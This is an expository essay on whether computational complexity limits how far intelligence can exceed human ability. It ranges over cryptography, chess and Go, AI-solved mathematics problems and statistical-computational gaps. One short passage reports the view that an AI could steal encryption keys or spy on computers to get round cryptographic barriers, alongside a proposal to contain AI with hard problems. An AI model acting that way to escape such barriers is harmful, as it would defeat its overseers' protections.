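Complexity classes ignore *constant factors*, such as the speed of the machine or the efficiency of the code. Gwern points out that good code and specialised hardware can make a program several orders of magnitude faster, which can matter more than its complexity class.

How much a speed-up helps depends on how fast the computation a task requires grows with the size of the problem, n. If it grows as n², a million-fold speed-up lets one agent handle problems 1,000 times as large as another's, so Gwern is right that the best agent's lead need not be slight. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same speed-up adds only about 20 to n, and the premise that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems is correct.

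A person with enough paper could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, but this equivalence ignores speed. If the person is a million times slower, an hour of the machine's work takes her 114 years. People sometimes infer from the equivalence that no machine could be fundamentally more capable than a person, but that doesn't follow when the difference in speed is this large.

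In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues more generally that if P differs from NP, the limit applies to human brains as well as computers, so it can't show which is more capable. He writes that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

Suppose neither of two route planners can guarantee the shortest route, but one typically produces routes 15 percent too long and the other 2 percent too long. The second has a clear advantage. Both face a problem of the same complexity class, so the difference comes from how good their rules of thumb are. Finding out how far people are from the ceiling therefore requires measuring how good people's rules of thumb are.

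### When typical instances are hard too

In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who says they study complexity theory, accepted the objections about worst cases and constant factors but argued that many problems are also hard in practice, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect this. One example was working out who wins from a random position in the board game Go. They wouldn't be surprised if a superintelligence couldn't do this even with a quantum computer the size of the galaxy, though it could still beat people at Go. Gwern replied that random Go positions don't come up naturally.

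A typical random SAT problem can be easy or hard, depending on how it is generated. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque generated problems in which every condition involved three variables. Their program quickly found a solution when there were few conditions per variable, and quickly found a contradiction when there were many. The problems were hardest at about 4.3 conditions per variable, where it is uncertain whether a solution exists.

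Cryptographers need problems that are hard almost every time, because a cipher that protects only some of its users is useless. The modern cipher AES-128, for example, scrambles a message in blocks of 16 characters using a secret 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows 32 characters of a message and their scrambled form. A wrong key has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of reproducing the first 16 characters, so about one wrong key among all the possible ones would pass. That key would almost certainly fail on the next 16, so the data determine the key, whereas with a one-time pad every message of the right length remains possible.

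But nobody knows a feasible way to find the key. Bitcoin miners, who run one of the world's largest guessing efforts, made about 10²¹ guesses a second in 2025. If their machines could test AES keys at that rate, finding one would take more than 5 billion years on average. With a million times more machines, it would still take about 5,400 years.

This method does work on shorter keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key for an older cipher in 56 hours. A 128-bit key has about 5 × 10²¹ times as many possibilities.

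Cryptographers have studied AES since 1998, and the best published general attack is only about four times faster than trying every key. Nobody has proved that a much faster attack doesn't exist. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't settle this, because it would concern only the worst cases, while a cipher needs typical keys to be hard to find. rfarell argues in *The Structure of Opacity* that a superintelligence would find the shortcuts that exist but couldn't create ones that don't, and couldn't always tell beforehand whether there was one to find. The computation limit on AES is therefore very well supported but not certain, and a more intelligent codebreaker would have a better chance of finding a shortcut if there is one.

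A quantum computer using a known method could find the key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for a 128-bit key. It has to carry out these steps one after another, so a machine that did a million a second would take about 460,000 years. A million such machines would cut the time only by a factor of 1,000, to about 460 years. Doubling the key length to 256 bits restores the original safety margin.

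Gwern agrees that an AI can't find an AES key by brute force but expects it to steal the key or spy on the computer instead. The commenter replies that an AI that needs physical access is not omnipotent, and that people would know what to guard. A post by the company Pebblebed similarly suggests that people who want barriers around AI should build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

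### How much faster hardware could get

A computer's power depends on how many operations its hardware performs per second and how efficient its algorithms are, as a computer scientist explained in Fortune (2023). The laws of physics limit hardware speed, but today's machines are very far from those limits.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

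minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit calculation, more than 200 million times that minimum. But each calculation erases perhaps thousands of bits, so the chip probably uses closer to 100,000 times the minimum for the bits it erases. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient. Computers that erase nothing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a practical one.

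Other limits apply to speed. Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd used a different definition of an operation and got about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. That computer would have to convert all its mass into energy for computing and would be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion. An Nvidia H100 chip weighs a kilogram or two and does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is slower than these limits by a factor of roughly 10³⁵.

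Closing this gap would let us solve problems about 3 × 10¹⁷ times larger when the number of steps grows as n², but the host who checks every guest list could handle only about 116 more guests.

Landauer's minimum doesn't make it physically impossible to find a 128-bit key by trying every possibility. If a computer erased just one bit for each key it tried, the search would take at least 10¹⁸ joules, or about 1 percent of the electricity the world uses in a year. In practice, testing a key erases thousands of bits or more, which raises the minimum to a decade or more of world electricity use. But for a 256-bit key, erasing even one bit per key tried would take more than a trillion times the energy that the Sun will emit in its lifetime.

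### Citing a complexity class without describing the task

The usual mistake is to cite a complexity class as proof that a task is infeasible, without asking which instances come up, how accurate the answer must be, and how much computing power is available. This mistake also appears in published proofs. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes the flaw in their proof.

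Van Rooij and colleagues imagine a machine that is given examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. The machine has to find a program of limited length that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They relate this task to a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, the machine is given examples of inputs and answers, and it is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The machine has to decide which is true. A fast machine that could learn from any examples could solve this problem quickly, so no such machine exists.

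But human behaviour has regularities that an arbitrary set of examples may lack. People playing chess follow the rules of chess, for instance, and what they see has the structure of natural images. A machine could therefore learn human behaviour well while failing on the artificial examples that make the general problem intractable. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every possible set of examples, which computer scientists already knew.

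Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection that programs learned to classify years ago. The proof's mathematics stays the same, so it would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, and even that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is. He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT problem intractable without checking whether each of its conditions involves only two variables, which would make it tractable.

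Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn. He argues that the method of learning also matters, because programs that learn images well start with built-in assumptions that suit images. Nobody knows whether equally suitable assumptions exist for human behaviour in general. A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would have to show that they don't exist, or that no machine could use them.

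Naam's chemistry example has the same gap. An exact calculation is infeasible for all but the smallest systems, but chemists comparing reactions usually need energies only to within about one kilocalorie per mole. An approximate method is then enough if it can reach that accuracy on the computers they have. Such methods exist for some molecules, but for others no known method is good enough.

The answers can differ completely between two tasks that both look like hopeless searches. Computation hardly limits a delivery firm planning a route through 200 stops, because the addresses cluster along real roads, a route that is 1 percent too long costs little extra, and the firm can run its computer overnight. Computation does limit a codebreaker attacking AES, because the key is chosen at random, a single wrong bit produces gibberish, and the search would take the largest computing effort on Earth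 billions of years.

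## Games, mathematics and algorithms: how much room is left above the best humans

Suppose a teacher wants to put five exam papers in order of quality by comparing two at a time. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can give at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations of results, which is too few to tell 120 orders apart. Every method therefore needs a seventh comparison in some cases.

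Seven comparisons are always enough to rank the five papers, and people have known how to do it since the 1950s. The teacher compares two pairs, then compares the better papers of the two pairs. That puts three papers in order and shows that a fourth ranks below the best of them. Two more comparisons place the fifth paper among those three, and the last two place the fourth. No superintelligence could guarantee a full ranking with fewer comparisons.

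Counting the possible orders gives a lower bound on how many comparisons a sorting method needs in the worst case, but sometimes no method can achieve it. For 12 papers, the bound is 29 comparisons, but a computer search in 1965 showed that every method needs at least 30.

Even when no improvement is possible on one measure, there can be room to improve on another. Programmers care about how many machine instructions a sorting routine takes, as well as how many comparisons. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found a routine that sorts five numbers in 42 instructions, compared with 46 for the human-written version it was tested against.

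### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and Shmuel Winograd soon proved that no method can do it with six.

Strassen's method also works on large matrices, because a program can cut each one into four blocks and treat the blocks like numbers. Each doubling of the size n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the number of steps grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. Later methods have lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries and a program has to write each one.

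Nobody knows where between 2 and 2.37 the true minimum exponent for matrix multiplication lies. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.37 is about 30 times n². But the methods behind the 2.37 figure have such large constant factors that nobody uses them, so the practical room for improvement could be larger or smaller than this.

The bounds are tighter for small matrices. The best known method for 3×3 matrices has used 23 multiplications since 1976, and mathematicians have proved that at least 19 are needed, so any improvement can save at most four.

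Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic scorer keeps the better versions, found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic then published a version that doesn't need complex numbers. People had missed this improvement for 56 years, though it was only 2 percent. Applied recursively to larger matrices, the method gives an exponent of 2.79, far from the best known exponent of 2.37. For 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known count of 23 multiplications.

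OpenAI made a much bigger claim on 26 October 2026, when it announced a disproof of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the guest-list problem. It holds that when each condition names three guests, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as cⁿ, where n is the number of guests and c is some fixed number above 1.

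If the disproof is right, some method needs only about 1.001ⁿ steps when n is large, and the same holds for any other base above 1. The fastest earlier method took about 1.31ⁿ steps, so 10¹⁵ steps were enough for nearly 130 guests. At 1.001ⁿ, they would be enough for about 35,000, although large constant factors could cancel the gain. The result wouldn't show that P equals NP, because 1.001ⁿ is still exponential. OpenAI has released the model's output, and experts have only begun to work through it.

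### What chess ratings show

Nobody has worked out the result of perfect play in chess, so estimates of the headroom come from games. Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which predict the average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 rating of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Komodo is 476 points ahead, so its expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−1.19)), or about 0.94 per game. If it has a 0.94 chance of winning each game and there are no draws, it wins at least three games out of five about 99.8 percent of the time.

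This calculation ignores draws. An expected score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88 percent of the games and draws the other 12 percent. Carlsen would then never win a game, and his best possible result, drawing all five, would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

In 2025 the top chess programs were rated about 3,650 on CCRL, a widely used list. If their ratings were directly comparable with human ratings, they would have an expected score of 0.99 per game against Carlsen at his peak. The comparison is only rough, because programs are rated on games against other programs and people on games against other people.

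More computing power still helps, but less and less. Doubling a program's thinking time typically gains it 50 to 100 rating points against a copy of itself without the extra time in fast games, and less in slow ones. At 50 points per doubling, a thousand times more computing power would add about 500 points, or fewer if the gain per doubling keeps shrinking.

Draws help to explain why the gains shrink. In 2020 DeepMind had its program AlphaZero play thousands of games of chess against itself. About 88 percent ended in draws when it had one second per move, and about 98 percent when it had a minute. Most experts believe perfect play leads to a draw. If so, every decisive game contains at least one losing mistake, and such mistakes became much rarer when AlphaZero had more time.

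A perfect player that beat such a program in 2 percent of games and drew the rest would score 0.51 points per game, a lead of only 7 Elo points. But a program playing a copy of itself may not exploit mistakes that both copies overlook, so a perfect player could win more than 2 percent of games. The lead would also be larger if games began from positions where one side is already in trouble, which organisers of computer tournaments now use to avoid too many draws.

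The computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured how the size of chess players' mistakes falls as their ratings rise, then extended the trend to zero mistakes. He estimated that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600 on the human scale. If that is right, Carlsen at his peak would score less than 2 points in 100 games against perfect play. The estimate extends the trend well beyond any human player and relies on a program to judge the mistakes.

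### Checkers and Go

People seem to have come much closer to perfect play in checkers than in chess. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved, after 18 years of computation, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten serious games in 45 years. His record suggests he was very close to the ceiling, although a perfect player might have beaten him more often than his human opponents did.

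Go players turned out to be much further from perfect play than they had thought. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Two years later, Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, after giving him a two-stone head start.

The programs aren't close to perfect either. In 2022 researchers trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to surround a large group of KataGo's stones without KataGo detecting the threat until too late, and it won almost every game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games. Ordinary matches against champions had not revealed this weakness. A perfect player would never lose a won position, so Go has room above the programs as well as above people.

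### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI to test AI systems. The problems at its hardest level, Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In July 2025, the best model solved 6.3 percent of them and most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*).

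GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13 percent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the level saturated.

These scores don't all come from the same version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) states that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Such errors can create a false ceiling. If the answer key were wrong for 12 of 50 problems, a perfect solver would score only 76 percent.

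OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used at the time, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, so there is no sign that the access helped it, although the difference could be due to chance.

A perfect score on these problems doesn't show that AI can do mathematics that people can't, because the people who wrote them already knew the answers. To show that, AI would have to solve problems that nobody has solved.

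### A fixed list of open problems

Claims that AI has solved open problems need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed.

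Less than a year later, Bloom himself chose 68 conjectures for a stricter test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). All were open in August 2026, and he considered them among the hardest and most interesting on his site. The AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and a time limit of 72 hours.

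GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five and cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, once for only $47. It solved two others in just one of three attempts each, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem.

One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. For four numbers, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ.

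The best human construction had brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this fraction of 2ⁿ can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough. Erdős and Leo Moser had proved long ago that it can't shrink faster than 1/√n, apart from a constant factor. People had known for decades that better constructions might exist within that limit, and Astra proved that some do.

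The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove an advanced result that the original proof could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. A quarter of the list was solved in less than three months, after mathematicians had worked on most of its problems for decades. The other 51 may be much harder, and a few might be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms.

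### The Jacobian conjecture

The clearest case is the 1939 conjecture that opens Smith's essay. It concerns rules that turn three numbers into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One can think of such a rule as moving points in space. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If this determinant is never zero, points very close together always end up in different places.

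Points far apart can still end up in the same place. A runner on a circular track, for example, reaches a new spot with every stride but returns to the start after a lap. According to the *Jacobian conjecture*, this can't happen with the rules described above if the determinant is a nonzero constant. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found using the company's model Claude Fable 5.

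The last of the three new numbers in his counterexample is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. It is zero at the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point, for example, it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other two new numbers also agree at all three points, so the rule sends these points to the same place, although its determinant is −2 everywhere.

Anyone who knows calculus can check the counterexample quickly, but finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao explains why blind search would almost certainly have failed. For a typical rule of this size, 1,299 terms in the determinant would have to cancel, while each of the rule's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

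The independent verification is about as strong as it can be. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that someone had checked the result in the proof checker Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms it in a different proof checker, Isabelle, and extends it to every higher dimension. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) has since added further examples in four and five dimensions. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

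Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then looked for a way that people could have found the counterexample. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he makes the simplest choice at each step and reaches essentially the same rule using only elementary algebra. This suggests that human mathematicians had the necessary techniques all along. But he knew that a counterexample existed and took his starting point from Alpöge's. Earlier mathematicians didn't know whether to look for a counterexample or a proof, let alone which of countless simple choices would work.

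The case is strong evidence that there is room above the best humans, because the answer was short and used old techniques, yet experts had missed it for 87 years. It is weaker evidence about what an AI can do alone, because another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, and Alpöge is an expert in related mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in announcements like this, outsiders can't tell how much human guidance the AI received.

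### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten research problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs contain no unproved steps.

The next release, on 6 October, was far larger and much less thoroughly checked. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Because OpenAI chose both the problems and the results, the ratio of about one group of results for every eleven problems isn't a success rate.

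A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, found seven relevant, and said only one had a Lean proof.

About 42 percent of the main results in the whole release have one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November and quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

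Even a Lean proof establishes only the exact statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. But a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, so the result may well stand even if the paper needs more work.

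Along with its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Outsiders can't yet count this as evidence, because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it, according to Hindustan Times.

Errors in some of these papers don't weaken the case for headroom much, because it rests on the Jacobian counterexample and the solutions to Erdős problems from Epoch AI's own runs, all of which have passed independent machine checks. The unchecked papers matter more for estimating how large the headroom is. If most of them are correct, people had left hundreds of solvable problems unsolved across many fields. Mathematicians might have solved many of these eventually, so the headroom is in how many problems anyone can solve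 in a given time.

### Why machines do so well at these tasks

Games, proofs and algorithms suit machine training because a program can mark the results. It can check who won a chess game, whether Lean accepts a proof, or how many multiplications an algorithm found by AlphaEvolve uses. A model can therefore attempt a problem thousands of times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Novels and peace treaties are harder to train on because no comparable program exists to mark them.

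A quick way to check answers isn't enough by itself to guide a search. A program can test an AES key almost instantly, but a nearly correct key gives no better a result than a random one, so failed attempts don't show which keys are closer to the right one. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, similarly says that coding and mathematics have "relatively smooth solution spaces" as well as answers that are easy to verify.

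Tasks where machines have beaten people are therefore not a fair sample of all tasks, so the room for improvement above human play in Go doesn't show how much room there is in other tasks. If machines have made little progress on a task, people may be near the ceiling, or nobody may have found a good way to train a machine for it. Before 2016, strong Go players could point to decades of failed programs as evidence of how good people were, but machines later beat the best of them.

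Posing good questions in mathematics may be a task of this kind. Buzzard told Roytburg in July 2026 that machines are "abysmal" at it, because the questions they pose are boring or obviously true or false. No checker can determine whether a question is worth asking, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures only how well AI solves problems that people have already posed. But by November, Infobae was reporting that several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of its own problems, because the questions were too specialised, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI had not answered a magazine's question about this.

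## When the data contain the answer but extracting it is too costly

Someone who fails to find a pattern often can't tell whether the data lack it or whether finding it takes too much computation. The standard example is the *planted clique* problem. Imagine a network of a million people in which a coin toss for each pair decides whether they know each other. Someone then secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. The task is to find the group from the list of who knows whom.

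Small groups in which everyone knows everyone also arise by chance. A group of k people contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that a particular group is fully connected is 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplying this by the number of possible groups gives the expected number of fully connected groups. Among a million people, that number is about 130 for groups of 33, about 0.0004 for groups of 34, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ for groups of 40. Anyone who finds 40 people who all know each other has therefore almost certainly found the planted group.

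*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) gives the general threshold as 2 log₂ n for a network of n people, or about 40 for a million. The formula is accurate only for very large networks, so the direct count is slightly lower. Well below the threshold, nobody could even tell whether someone had planted a group.

Checking every group of 40 people would find the answer, but there are about 10¹⁹² such groups. The simplest fast method is to count how many people each person knows. The average is 500,000, and chance typically moves the count by about 500 either way. Belonging to a planted group of 1,000 adds about 500 acquaintances, but roughly 160,000 outsiders have at least that many extra by chance. Counting therefore works only for groups of at least several thousand.

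A better method gives each person a score based on the scores of her acquaintances, and repeats this until the scores settle. Members of the group keep raising one another's scores, while an outsider's extra acquaintances are scattered across the network. Methods like this can detect groups of about √n people in a network of n, or 1,000 in a network of a million. The range between about 40 and 1,000 is the *statistical-computational gap*, where the data contain the answer but no known fast method extracts it.

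### Paying to find smaller groups

The figure of 1,000 is approximate because better methods and more computing power both lower it. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) describes a 2015 method that finds groups of about 0.61√n, or 607 people, in little more time than it takes to read the network.

To find smaller groups, one can pick a person and search only among her acquaintances. If she belongs to the group, the search still includes all the other members but only half the outsiders, so the method can find a group smaller by a factor of √2. Most people don't belong to the group, however, so one has to try thousands of them. Halving the detectable size takes roughly a million times as much work.

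Kunisky and Mao greatly reduced the computation this search needs by counting certain patterns of links in the network. The table applies their growth rates to a million people and leaves out constant factors, which could be large.

| Group size | Steps with earlier methods | Steps with Kunisky and Mao's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 303 | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 152 | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
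| 76 | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Given the same data, a chip that does 10¹⁵ steps a second would need about 32 million years to find a group of 76 with the earlier methods and about 500 years with the new ones.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Mathematicians have proved that exhaustive search works above the lower threshold and that several fast methods work for groups of around √n. They have only conjectured that no fast method works far below √n. In one precise version of the conjecture, no polynomial-time method can find groups of size n^(1/2 − ε) or smaller, for any fixed ε above zero. A proof would show that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method could find the largest fully connected group in any network.

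The evidence is decades of failed attempts, plus proofs that particular families of methods fail. One family is *low-degree polynomials*, formulas that add up products of a few entries from the data, such as a count of triangles of mutual acquaintances. Wein argues that these formulas capture most of the best known methods for problems of this kind. They provably fail for groups far smaller than √n.

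But a method outside such a family can succeed where the whole family fails. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown bits, and each equation states whether the sum of three of them is odd or even. The task is to tell whether the equations come from a hidden solution or have random answers. Low-degree polynomials need roughly 32,000 (1,000^1.5) equations to do this. School algebra, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, needs at most a few thousand.

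The algebra works because every equation is correct. If 1 percent of them were wrong, the sum of 100 equations would be right only about 57 percent of the time. Researchers believe that with errors like this, the problem really is hard with fewer than about 32,000 equations.

The planted group has no such errors, since all its members know each other. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) points out that this weakens the case for the conjecture, because other algebraic methods have beaten the predicted limits on error-free problems. It recommends more confidence in a version where some links within the group are missing. Some doubt remains even for problems with errors, since Wein reports that researchers have recently refuted a general conjecture that no fast method succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail on a broad class of these problems.

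The gap is a good guide to what today's methods can do but a weaker one to what a superintelligence could do, because a single clever idea has closed similar gaps before.

### Measuring information for a limited reasoner

Fast methods may be unable to distinguish a very large network with a small planted group from one without. A *pseudorandom generator* is designed to create the same difficulty by turning a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses.

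Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string. By Shannon's measure, the string has only 256 bits of uncertainty, because the seed determines the whole string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an observer with limited computing time and no access to the seed, the string's uncertainty is close to its full length. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

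Shannon's measure differs here because it assumes unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead consider only the predictors that a particular reasoner can use. If X is the data and Y is what the reasoner wants to know, then

usable information = lowest average error without X − lowest average error with X

The error of a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to what happened, so it is measured in bits. If the reasoner can use every possible predictor, this formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

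For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four settings of the switches are equally likely. The switches determine whether the lamp is on, so by Shannon's measure they carry 1 bit of information about it. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, gives each switch its own weight and adds them up. Its best forecast is 50 percent for every setting, so the information it can use is zero. With a third input that records whether the switches match, the same model can predict the lamp perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

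The third input contains only information that was already in the first two, but computation has made it usable. The data-processing inequality rules out any such gain in Shannon's measure. Usable information can also depend on direction, while Shannon's measure is the same both ways. A computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them quickly from the product.

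Usable information concerns one question at a time. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure a reasoner can learn from a whole body of data. They consider all programs that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average error that remains

both in bits. They call the length of the chosen program the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining error its *time-bounded entropy*. Random bits have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that guesses evenly does as well as any other. A repetitive text has little of either. Photographs of animals have more epiplexity, because a program needs many learned rules to predict them well.

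Shannon's measure of information does not account for the computation needed to extract it. The game program AlphaZero is an example. It started with only the rules of a game and a training procedure, both short, and learned by playing against itself. By Shannon's measure it gained almost no information, but the trained network contains a great deal of strategy that nobody could work out from the rules in a reasonable time.

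We can roughly estimate the epiplexity of data by watching a model learn from it. Suppose the model's error falls steadily from 5 bits per word to 3 over a million words, then stops falling. The area between the error curve and its final level is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, so the model has learned about a million bits of structure. The remaining 3 bits per word count as noise for that model, though a stronger one might predict some of them. So far, Finzi and colleagues have proved only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, a rate far slower than the growth they see in natural data.

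### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links in a chain could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Gwern quotes a passage in which Naam gave some important cases of protein folding as examples of exponentially difficult problems.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single natural proteins, without simulating how the chain folds. It had learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so the comparison suggests which parts of the chain lie close together.

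CASP, a contest held every two years, tests such programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictions for single protein chains had the right overall fold for every target.

This success is consistent with folding being exponentially hard in the worst case. Natural proteins are a special set because evolution favours chains that fold reliably. The programs also used data beyond the sequence of the chain being folded, and Yuan and colleagues found that the programs tended to do better on proteins with more known relatives. Learning made the computation unnecessary in most cases, but it required decades of laboratory measurements.

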